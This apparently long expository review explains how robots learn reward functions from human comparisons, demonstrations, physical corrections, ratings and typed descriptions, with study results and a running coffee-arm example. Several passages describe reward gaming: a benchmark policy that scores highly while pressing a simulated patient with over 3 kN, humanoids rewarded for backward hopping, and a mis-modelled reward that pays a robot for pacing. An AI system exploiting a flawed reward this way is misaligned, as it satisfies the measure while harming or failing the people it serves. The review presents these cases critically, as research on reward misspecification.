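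Ranking the features first probably made the participants more consistent than someone who had never thought about the matter. Letting people answer "about equal" can also help when they are unsure. The software then assumes that people notice a difference only when it exceeds some threshold. In simulations, this option reduced the number of wrong answers.

Even informative questions can be tiresome, and people have little reason to keep answering them if they can't see the robot learning. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) simulated people who ranked four movements 30 times. With eight features, the movements in the most informative questions had an average true reward of about zero throughout, on a scale from −1 to 1. The movements from their own method, CMA-ES-IG, averaged 0.75. This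 fits the low rating that real users gave the most informative questions when they taught a robot handovers and gestures.

### A demonstration first, then questions

Demonstrations and comparisons complement each other. Palan and colleagues combined them in a method called DemPref. The demonstration gives the robot a rough belief about the weights, and the comparisons refine it.

Bıyık and colleagues later proved that this order is at least as informative as the reverse. Under their model, a demonstration adds the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. In experiments by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, software that could choose which kind of feedback to request also did best with demonstrations early and comparisons later.

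In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. On a simulated Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one because they made the robot more confident in slightly wrong reward weights.

The 2019 user study involved 15 people, six of them with experience in robotics. They taught a real Fetch arm a preference set by the experimenters, which was to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person taught it with DemPref, giving one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, giving five demonstrations. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers so that the two methods would do about equally well with a simulated teacher. They then trained the robot in simulation with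 each learned reward and had it perform the task in a slightly different scene.

Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future training. The robots that had learned from demonstrations alone often didn't move toward the target. In several cases the software had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test scene the block was closer, so approaching the target earned less reward than staying away. The coffee arm has a similar problem when it moves to the second room.

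Many participants had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and one described themselves as not "kinetically gifted", but they didn't rate DemPref as easier to use. Several complained that the computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, and one found the questions hard to judge. The waiting is less of a problem now. In Dennler and colleagues' experiment, software took less than a second to pick from 1,000 or 1,500 stored movements.

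### Questions about rooms that don't exist

All these questions were about the scene in front of the robot, which may not offer the most informative choice. Suppose the coffee arm has to determine whether the weights are c = 0.6 and p = 0.7 or c = 2 and p = 3. Both sets make C the best path in the first room, and asking about B and C there gives 0.22 bits of information. In the second room, where C is 4 m long, the same question gives 0.73 bits, because one set of weights strongly favours B and the other favours C.

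*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for such rooms. It samples several different sets of weights from the robot's current belief, plans the best movement for each, and finds the pair of movements that would make the most informative question. It repeats this for many imagined layouts and keeps the best. The person sees only the final question, as two paths drawn on a picture of the scene.

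The method suits our example well because one of its test tasks has a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table. Twenty-five people, recruited on a university campus, taught that task and a delivery route through streets. They answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The experimenters told them to prefer paths that kept the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. Tung and colleagues could therefore check the answers against a "true" reward, with weights of −2.0 for passing over electronics, −1.0 for path length and −0.1 for passing over fruit or accessories.

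| Method | Match with true reward, coffee | Match with true reward, delivery | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random movements in random layouts | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Best guess so far with random variations, one layout | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The figures are medians, and a match of 1 means the learned reward rises and falls exactly in step with the true one. The gap between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other gaps in accuracy were. Participants also reported the lowest mental workload with CRED.

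It is reasonable to ask anyone at home for six clicks. Six were enough because the software already had the right features and needed only four or five weights, and because every participant had a clear rule to follow. People may answer less reliably when they have to imagine how they would feel about an arm in a room they have never seen. A drawing of a path also can't convey how it feels when the arm comes close.

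### Pushing the arm and switching it off

Sometimes a person realizes what they want only when the robot starts to do something else. If a robot arm heads for a laptop, for example, they may push it aside. For a long time, most software treated a push as a disturbance to absorb or as a change to the current movement only, so the person had to push again the next time.

To learn a reward from the push, the software first works out a whole new path. It keeps the start and end of the planned path fixed and bends the rest smoothly through the new position, moving nearby points most. It then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced. If the person moved the cup 20 cm to the left, away from the laptop, the most likely weights are those that give the 20 cm path a higher reward than a 5 cm or 40 cm one. Every bent path ends at the same place, so the software can't learn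 from a push how much the person wants the coffee.

A simpler version treats the correction as a comparison in which the person preferred the corrected path to the original. This is safer when the person can't push with much precision. If a frail person manages to move a stiff robot arm by only 5 cm, the full model treats 5 cm as exactly the change they wanted, while the simpler version treats the new path only as better than the old one.

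Corrections take little effort when the robot is mostly right and the person is already beside it. They need no separate teaching session. But the person has to notice the problem in time and be strong and confident enough to push a moving machine, which makes corrections a poor choice for a fast or heavy robot.

Pressing the off switch, the bluntest correction, means that the person would rather the arm stop where it is than finish the movement. Suppose the arm has gone 0.3 m along path A when the person presses it. The cost formula gives stopping there a cost of only 0.3, which is lower than the cost of any path to the table. The software would therefore predict that everyone would switch the arm off at once, and it would learn almost nothing from the press.

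Adding a feature for undelivered coffee fixes this. If its penalty is the same as for 1.5 m, the total penalty for stopping is 1.8. With β = 5, a person for whom c is 0.1 would press the button about 5% of the time, and one for whom c is 0.6 would press it 88% of the time, so a press is now strong evidence about how much the person cares about the laptop.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan add that people also choose which type of feedback to give. If someone could have nudged the robot's arm but switched the robot off instead, they probably saw no small correction that would have fixed the problem. This is a sensible inference for software to make, although someone who panicked may not have considered the alternatives.

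### Ratings

A person comparing two terrible movements can say which is less terrible, but not that both are bad. They can do so with ratings, where they watch one clip at a time and put it in a class, such as bad, neutral or good.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the classes. At each step of training, their method takes one clip from every class, ranks the clips by predicted return and measures how far the ranks are from the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the error is

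((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

The software then adjusts the reward to reduce this error. It doesn't assume that "good" is as far above "neutral" as "neutral" is above "bad", and it allows clips in the same class to differ. A hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes put 4,000 pairs of clips in order, though these pairs are far from independent evidence.

Eight people rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. The experimenters explained what counted as good and bad behaviour, for example that several hops in a row were better than one, and one was better than falling over. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and could skip a clip or add a new class. They rated 159 clips of the arm or 115 of the hopper, and the software used 100 of these.

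Hoppers trained on the resulting rewards reached an average return of 1,410 on the task's standard reward, compared with 724 for an older method that learned from the same ratings. The study took about an hour. Participants rated the overall workload at a low 2.1 out of 7, but seven of the eight had a background in AI or another area of computing. The experiment compared only two ways of using ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with comparisons.

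Ratings can be inconsistent because a person's standards shift. Jeon, Milli and Dragan cite evidence that people praise or scold a robot according to what they expected of it. A person may rate the same clumsy hop highly after watching ten falls but poorly after ten clean runs. Kharyal and colleagues' method can handle random inconsistency of this kind, as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average.

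### A learned correction to a written reward

A household robot rarely has to start from nothing, since its makers will have written some sort of reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep that reward and learn only what to add to it:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here r⁰ is the existing reward, which could also come from a language model or from demonstrations. The correction r′ is a neural network trained on comparisons. For the coffee arm, r⁰ might penalise path length and time spent over the laptop, and r′ could add a penalty the designer left out, for moving close to the person, provided that the network's input includes the person's position.

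The network can add or subtract at most 1 at each step, and Cao and colleagues scale r⁰ to a similar size, so the correction can outweigh the written reward where the two conflict. They also tested a written reward with its sign reversed. The robot learned nothing from that reward alone but succeeded every time with the correction. The network receives r⁰ as an input, so it can learn that low values are good.

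Most of the experiments used a scripted teacher that answered comparisons according to the task's true reward. When the teacher answered 500 comparisons instead of the standard 5,000, robots with a written starting reward still succeeded at least 85% of the time, while PEBBLE, a common method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, fell below 60%. A starting reward also made the robot less sensitive to wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, success at pressing a button was 99% with a hand-written starting reward and 16% without one. When 15% were wrong, success was 46% with one and 2% without.

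Real people have played a much smaller part. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. But the screen also showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so the volunteers weren't relying on their judgement alone. Cao and colleagues also ran the learned policies on a real arm, but those policies were trained on comparisons from the scripted teacher.

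### How many answers, and whose preference

| Study | People | What each task required | Whose preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues | 15 | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | The experimenters' |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | 15 in simulation, 12 with a robot | 15 comparisons per method | Their own |
| Dennler and colleagues | 14 | Five minutes of ranking three movements at a time | Their own |
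| Tung and colleagues | 25 | 6 comparisons per method | The experimenters' |
| Kharyal and colleagues | 8 | 100 ratings | The experimenters', as guidance |
| Cao and colleagues | 5 | 400 comparisons in total | The experimenters' |

The range from 6 to 400 comparisons mostly reflects how much the software has to learn. Tung and colleagues needed only a handful of weights for predefined features, while Cao and colleagues trained a neural network that also had to learn which aspects of the robot's raw state mattered. At ten seconds each, 400 comparisons take over an hour, which few people would spend on one household task. A robot that learns from its owner will therefore need either good features or a model already trained on large collections of robot data. With features, six answers may be enough, but only if the features include everything that matters in the task, such as the cat.

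Experimenters who assign a preference can measure exactly how well the software recovers it, but nobody has to work out what they want. There is no true reward to check against when people work out and teach their own preferences, as in the handover experiment. The 2019 comparison study could likewise report which final movement people favoured, but not how close the learned weights were to the right ones.

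The evidence therefore best supports a limited claim, that people who know what they want can convey it in a few minutes, without writing a number, to a robot that already measures the right things. They don't need to be good at controlling the robot, because one rough demonstration is enough to start from, and they don't need to answer perfectly if the software allows for mistakes. A person with no settled view about how close the arm should come may give clear answers on Monday and different ones on Friday, and a fixed set of weights cannot represent both.

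## How a learned reward function goes wrong, and what the robot should ask next

A person who teaches the coffee arm by picking clips never writes a number, but someone has already chosen what the arm measures (length, time over the laptop and time close to the person), the formula that turns an answer into a belief about the weights, and the questions the arm can ask. Reward learning therefore shifts the design work to these choices. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) argues that designers can't even list all the features in advance. Almost any designer will think of efficiency and the angle of the cup, but what counts as "close" to a person or "around" a laptop differs from one user to the next.

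### A feature the arm does not have

If the designer leaves time close to the person out of the reward features, the arm's costs in the first room are 1.0 + 2c for path A, 1.4 for B and 2.0 for C, so B beats C whatever c is. A person who wants the arm to keep its distance demonstrates C. With β = 5, the arm gives this demonstration a probability below 5% under any value of c. The closest explanation its features allow is concern for the laptop, so if it started with c = 0.1 and c = 0.6 equally likely, it now assigns 78% to c = 0.6, even though the person was concerned about their own space.

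Software can detect the problem by estimating β along with the weights. Suppose the arm starts with equal probabilities for β = 5 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that the person chooses at random. After the demonstration of C, it assigns a probability of 92% to β = 0. If the person had demonstrated B, it would have assigned 64% to β = 5. A low β for every set of weights therefore suggests that something is missing from the list.

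Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested this sign in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people guided a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee past a laptop. The software had a feature for distance to the laptop but none for distance to the person. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights, but when they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, β was low for every set of weights.

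The sign disappeared from some demonstrations when the participants' starting position changed instead of the arm's. Some paths that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop, so the software inferred with high confidence that those participants cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations would help, because this coincidence rarely persists when the layout changes.

In a second experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct the height or tilt of the cup. When the arm lacked the relevant feature, software that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain got significantly closer to the desired movement than software that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When the arm had the feature, the two did about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the first kind of software, but they did not rate it as better at understanding the task. This is expected,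 because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

To learn the right reward function, the robot needs a new feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot whose estimate of β falls below a threshold asks the person to teach it one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the teaching method, which uses *feature traces*. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each trace. This can take some effort. In one comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated teacher gave 10 traces for every missing feature before teaching the task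 itself. The paper's own method skips the traces and did better whenever a feature was missing.

Traces can also be ambiguous. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table edge, and it changes the arm's posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the robot repeat the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. Only the objects change, so only they can explain why the movement became acceptable. In one test, the laptop mattered and a cup next to it didn't. Given traces of the arm, none of the four models could single out the laptop. Given edits that moved the laptop, one learned roughly the right feature, and the other three either marked too large an area or failed to connect the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces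 themselves and plan a user study.

### Typing the correction

It may be easier to tell the robot what it is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) describes FLEX, in which a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model edits the list of features. If the current list can't account for the correction, the model adds a feature and writes code to measure it. It then widens features that are too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronics, and finally removes features that look irrelevant. The weights still come from demonstrations.

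One test sequence shows why a robot might need all three edits. The user first asks the arm to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking the bowl matters, and then to avoid the laptop. When the bowl and the laptop overlap, the two features conflict, so the user tells the arm to ignore the bowl. Then a phone appears beside the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the user is satisfied, although the arm has no feature for phones. Like a wrong weight, a missing feature can stay hidden while the robot behaves well. This one shows only when someone takes the laptop away and the arm carries coffee over the phone.

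In seven simulated grid scenarios, FLEX scored 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 to 1.00, and asking the language model once to rewrite the whole list scored 0.64 to 0.99. In a separate check of 105 trials, each of the three steps made a wrong edit 4% to 9% of the time.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience with robots, then tried FLEX and two simpler methods on a simulated arm. One simpler method only added features, and the other started from a long list and only removed them. Each participant used each method on a different task: carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They gave five corrections per task by watching the arm's current movement next to the ideal one and typing what was wrong.

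Participants rated FLEX higher than the add-only method on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Compared with the remove-only method, the difference was significant only for understanding (p = 0.031). Ratings of ease of use and collaboration did not differ significantly. The participants' corrections also led to the right reward when the researchers combined them with demonstrations on a real arm, but experts gave those demonstrations. Five novices are too few to show whether inexperienced users do as well as the others.

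FLEX also relied on the simulation's list of properties for each object, such as "electronic" or "metal", which let the model widen a feature by picking a label. A real kitchen wouldn't provide these lists. The model also relies on common sense, which fails for unusual preferences, such as wanting the cup next to the laptop to drink while typing. And from "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX can learn that laptops matter, but not that they should matter more than they already do.

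### Demonstrations on a table with no laptop

A complete list of features is still not enough if the evidence leaves a weight open. Suppose the person gives every demonstration on a table with no laptop. Every path then spends 0 seconds over the laptop, and its cost is

length + c × 0 + p × seconds close to the person

Because the weight c has dropped out, every demonstration is exactly as probable with c = 0.1 as with c = 6. By Bayes' rule, the arm's belief about c therefore stays where it started, however many demonstrations it sees. The reward is *underspecified*. Software that reports a single best estimate will still give some number for c, perhaps the zero it started from. With c at zero, when someone puts a laptop on the table, the arm takes path A and carries the coffee over the laptop.

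This failure is easy to detect because the feature has the same value in every path the person could have shown. It is just as easy to fix, since someone can put a laptop on the table or the robot can ask about an imagined room that contains one.

It is harder to detect a laptop that was on the table while the person was thinking about something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care and have had too much to think about. To represent this, they give each feature its own β:

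P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

If the β for the laptop is 0, the laptop's weight drops out of the calculation, as it did on the empty table. Software with a single β for all features would instead infer from the varying distances that the laptop hardly matters.

The ASQ method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it. A language model first discards features that seem irrelevant to the task. ASQ then compares the spread of each remaining feature with its spread in simulated demonstrations, some by teachers who attended to that feature and some by teachers who ignored it. It picks the most probable set of neglected features, names them and asks for new demonstrations.

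ASQ on its own would probably miss the empty table. With no laptop there, the time spent over it doesn't vary, which looks like perfect control. The software should therefore first check that a feature was able to vary.

### Naming the feature before a demonstration

Merker and colleagues tested the request on a real Franka arm with 12 people who had moderate experience of robots. Each person taught the arm under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about, with an experimenter reading its lines aloud. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance to a person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other.

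The main measure was the change in *normalised reward*. To compute it, the software selects the movements that the learned reward ranks highest and scores them with the true reward, on a scale from the worst available movements to the best. Participants also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire and named their favourite condition.

| Before the demonstration, the robot | Change in normalised reward | Workload, out of 100 | Favourite of |
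|---|---|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| showed its best attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The effect on reward was significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), which supported the first hypothesis. The results did not support the other two, since naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload (p = 0.48) and participants did not prefer it (p = 0.62). Some participants liked seeing an actual movement they could repair, and one spoke of making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

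The gain was small, about 0.04 of the full range compared with either alternative, and it depended on how the software used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the software used the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature and the old ones as evidence about the rest. Without this weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When the weighting was applied to all three conditions, they did not differ significantly. The explanation therefore helped mainly by indicating to the software what the person was attending to.

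The demonstrations themselves showed little improvement on the named feature. Average distance from the person, for example, was 0.412 on the feature's scale without guidance and 0.418 after an explanation, while the spread between participants grew from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous prompt. When told that the robot was unsure about a distance, some people showed a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. A prompt such as "show me how close is still acceptable" might have worked better.

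The robot always named the right feature because the experimenters had chosen it. The study therefore tested the request but not whether the robot could detect neglected features, which the researchers tested only in simulation.

### Ten comparisons with and without an explanation

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to give them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses the same diagnosis to choose comparison queries. Before the first question, the method edits the robot's belief about how much each feature matters. It keeps the belief for features that the demonstrations covered well, makes it completely open for neglected features, and moves it close to zero for irrelevant ones. The robot then follows the usual rule of asking the most informative question, which now selects pairs of movements that differ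 in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

Twelve people compared simulated movements of the coffee arm in four conditions: with the edited belief, the explanation, both or neither. In each condition they answered 10 queries for each of two tasks, one in which the laptop was neglected and one in which the person was. Both the edited belief (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) improved the normalised reward after 10 answers. Their effect sizes were 0.92 and 0.87, measured as partial eta squared, which is the share of variation a factor explains after removing the other effects and stable differences between people. Each also helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002, effect size 0.58).

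| Condition | Gain over the standard method, in standard deviations | Workload, out of 100 | Average rank, 1 = best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited belief | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of the difference between conditions across participants. A value of 5.84 means that nearly everyone's result improved by a similar amount, not that the arm's movement became almost six times better. Similar improvements are easier to achieve when everyone starts from the same simulated demonstrations and follows the same instructions.

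Explanations made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002, effect size 0.58) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026, effect size 0.38), and reduced workload (p = 0.002, effect size 0.60). The results did not support two other hypotheses: that explanations would make participants feel the questions better covered what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.11), and that participants would prefer the conditions with explanations (p = 0.23).

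One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and the robot can learn little about this from answers that consider only that feature. A weight such as c sets how much the laptop counts relative to length, but someone who attends only to the laptop will pick path C over path A whether c is 0.1 or 6. Their answer shows that the laptop matters, but not how much. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about balancing that feature against the rest. The robot should therefore name the feature for the first few questions and then ask about the whole movement, though nobody has yet tested when to switch.

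Merker and colleagues also compared workload with that of the 12 people who had given demonstrations after an explanation. Comparisons were far less physically demanding, at 3.8 against 31.7 out of 100 (p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly, at 17.4 against 24.2. The two groups were different people, and only the demonstration group had a real arm to push.

In a final trial, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter, and the reward function included the cat as a feature. When the demonstrations did not take the cat into account, the standard method still brought the knife substantially closer to it after 10 queries than the method with the edited belief did.

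### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

The arm can have the right features and varied evidence and still learn the wrong reward if people don't choose between clips the way the formula assumes. The usual formula predicts their choices from the total reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example where this seems wrong. Each step has a reward of −1, so two clips of two steps each have the same total, −2. If only one clip moves towards the goal, most people will prefer it, but the formula gives both clips an equal chance of being chosen.

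*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a more dramatic example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it leaves out the crash, but people will probably prefer the second.

An alternative formula assumes that people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available decision:

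regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the highest return the robot can still get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest it can get if it takes action a first. If each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0. A step away has a regret of 2, one for the wasted step and one for the step back. The 2022 paper found that this formula fitted real people's choices better than summed reward did.

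If people judge individual decisions but the software treats their judgments as comparisons of total reward, it may learn a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Rewards of 1.5 and −0.5, which add 1.5 to every step, fit comparisons between clips of equal length just as well. With those rewards, a robot can earn a total of 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it is rewarded for pacing, like the robot with the badly shaped reward.

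A wrong formula often produces a low β, but so does a missing feature, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell the two apart. In their experiment, people who wanted the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the feature favoured lowering it immediately, so good demonstrations looked careless. A practitioner can separate the causes by giving a few testers a known reward and checking which formula best predicts their choices.

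The practitioner can then change the formula or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach. They showed some participants the totals or regrets of the clips, trained others to judge by one of these, and changed only the wording of the question for the rest. Both showing the numbers and training people brought their choices close to the intended formula. But a robot that could show the true numbers would not need to ask. Rewording is the easiest of the three, but it had significant effects only for some formulas in some settings. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, their choices matched neither formula, possibly because the session was too tiring.

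### Tired and inconsistent answers

Software can easily mistake a tired person's answers for a weak preference. The clearest sign of tiredness is a different answer to the same easy question. A robot that picks the most informative question will rarely detect this, because it treats β, the assumed reliability of the person's answers, as known and so assigns almost no value to repeating a question. Repeating one occasionally is still worthwhile as a check on β. If the answers disagree, the robot can lower β, which makes it learn less from each answer, or stop asking questions for the day.

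People may be less willing to keep answering questions that seem pointless. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it asks the person to choose between a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that never stacks them. The robot learns from the answer, but the person now thinks it has forgotten about stacking.

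Habibian and colleagues therefore choose questions that also show people what the robot has learned. In the dish example, both movements would stack the dishes and differ only in height. In their simulations and user studies, the robot learned about as fast as one that chose questions only for how informative the answers would be, and people better understood what it had learned. With questions chosen only for information, people understood this no better than with random questions.

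Some inconsistency is deliberate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers because they knew a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Someone who changes their mind between Monday and Friday isn't making mistakes on either day. With a lower β, the robot would treat both days' answers as noise, when it should ask what has changed.

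### Preferences that the experimenters chose

In the experiments on corrections, explanations, comparisons and FLEX, participants taught the robot a preference that the experimenters had given them. Bobu and colleagues explain that people differ in how they want a task done, so without a common target the researchers would have had to estimate each person's true preference as well as test the algorithm. A method that can't recover a known preference is also unlikely to recover a hidden one. But success under these conditions may be weak evidence of how well a method would work at home.

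The objection is most serious for ASQ. It is meant to find out whether a person who passes the laptop at varying distances is indifferent or distracted, but the experimenters told participants that the laptop mattered and reminded them before every condition, so nobody had the option of being indifferent. The poor demonstrations that the robot had to make up for also didn't come from the participants' own lapses. The study shows that software can make better use of a demonstration when it has information about what the person was attending to, but not whether people at home would correct what they had overlooked.

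The robot's explanation could even create a preference the user didn't have. Someone who has never thought about the laptop may take "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" as a hint that the distance should matter, and teach the arm a detour they don't want. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether the feature matters at all. Researchers could test this with participants who have their own preferences, by having the robot ask only some of them that question and checking with everyone a week later whether they still want the detour.

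## Describing the behaviour in words and letting a language model write the reward

A typed correction can change which features a robot's reward contains, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. A language model can also write the whole reward from a description. A person might type "Bring me the coffee, keep it away from my laptop and don't crowd me". The model would reply with a short program that measures the length of the path, the time over the laptop and the time close to the person, and gives each a weight. The model has to choose these weights, and the person doesn't see them.

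### One round of Eureka

Reward code rarely works well at the first attempt, so most methods revise it in a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, calls this *iterative reward design*. It automates the trial and error that experts do by hand. Inverse reward design, which has the same initials, is a different method.

Two systems published in 2024, Eureka and Text2Reward, established the approach. In one run of Eureka, the task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but not the simulator's built-in reward. It wrote eight candidate rewards, all of which ran when checked. Eureka trained a policy on each candidate for a million steps and measured how often it pressed the button. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.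 Eureka kept the best policy's reward and gave the model a summary of how the values of its components, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model used this summary to write a revised reward for the next round.

Text2Reward gives the language model a hand-written outline of the simulator instead of its source code. In its interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained robot and types what is wrong, and the model revises the reward. An older system, Language to Rewards (2023), has the model set only the weights of ready-made reward terms. A planner then works out the movement without training a policy, so the person can soon type another correction.

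Eureka relies on a benchmark that measures success, but a household that wants its coffee served in a particular way has no such measure. RDA, a method from 2026, replaces the measure with a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. The model uses still frames from a video of the robot to rate how fully the robot completed each part of the task.

### Fourteen methods and thirty design choices

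Each of these methods came with its own tests, which made them hard to compare. Bird's-Eye View therefore introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in shared software, and compares six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the six methods each had a budget of five rounds with eight rewards per round, which meant training 40 policies per task. The sixth, CARD, trained about a tenth as many.

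The methods' results were surprisingly similar. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards instead of revising only the best reward, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. Later rounds helped less than earlier ones, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted their weights.

The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written one, on a scale where 0 means both rewards lead to the same best policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten robot arm tasks, the generated rewards started at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. So the loop can produce better policies without recovering the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote.

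BIRD also tested 30 design choices by adding them to existing methods. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by how often their policies succeeded at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

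Adding tips on reward engineering to the prompt was among the 26 choices without a clear benefit, so advice that sounds sensible to an expert may not improve a language model's rewards.

The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. The second-place method, ERA-U, relied on a vision-language model's ratings and had no access to the benchmark score. This is encouraging for tasks with no ready-made measure of success, as long as a camera can show whether the robot succeeded.

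### A high score for a painful scratch

A camera often can't show this. Two people watched 257 clips of policies from these methods and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The researchers compared the ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: an arm presses buttons, opens drawers and moves objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
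| MuJoCo: simple bodies run, hop, swim or reach | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: an arm feeds, washes or scratches a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Assistax, people rated the robot too generously. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the clips often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's scores were too generous because they reward upright forward movement that neither rater would call walking.

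One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, so including the right feature was not enough to prevent this.

The raters also judged *naturalness*, or whether the robot did the task the way they expected. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's own reward, which no language model helped write.

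Both raters were authors of the paper, though they didn't know which method produced each clip. On the few clips both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76. But the main warning doesn't depend on small differences in ratings, since few people would accept being scratched with 3 kN of force or mistake backward hopping for walking.

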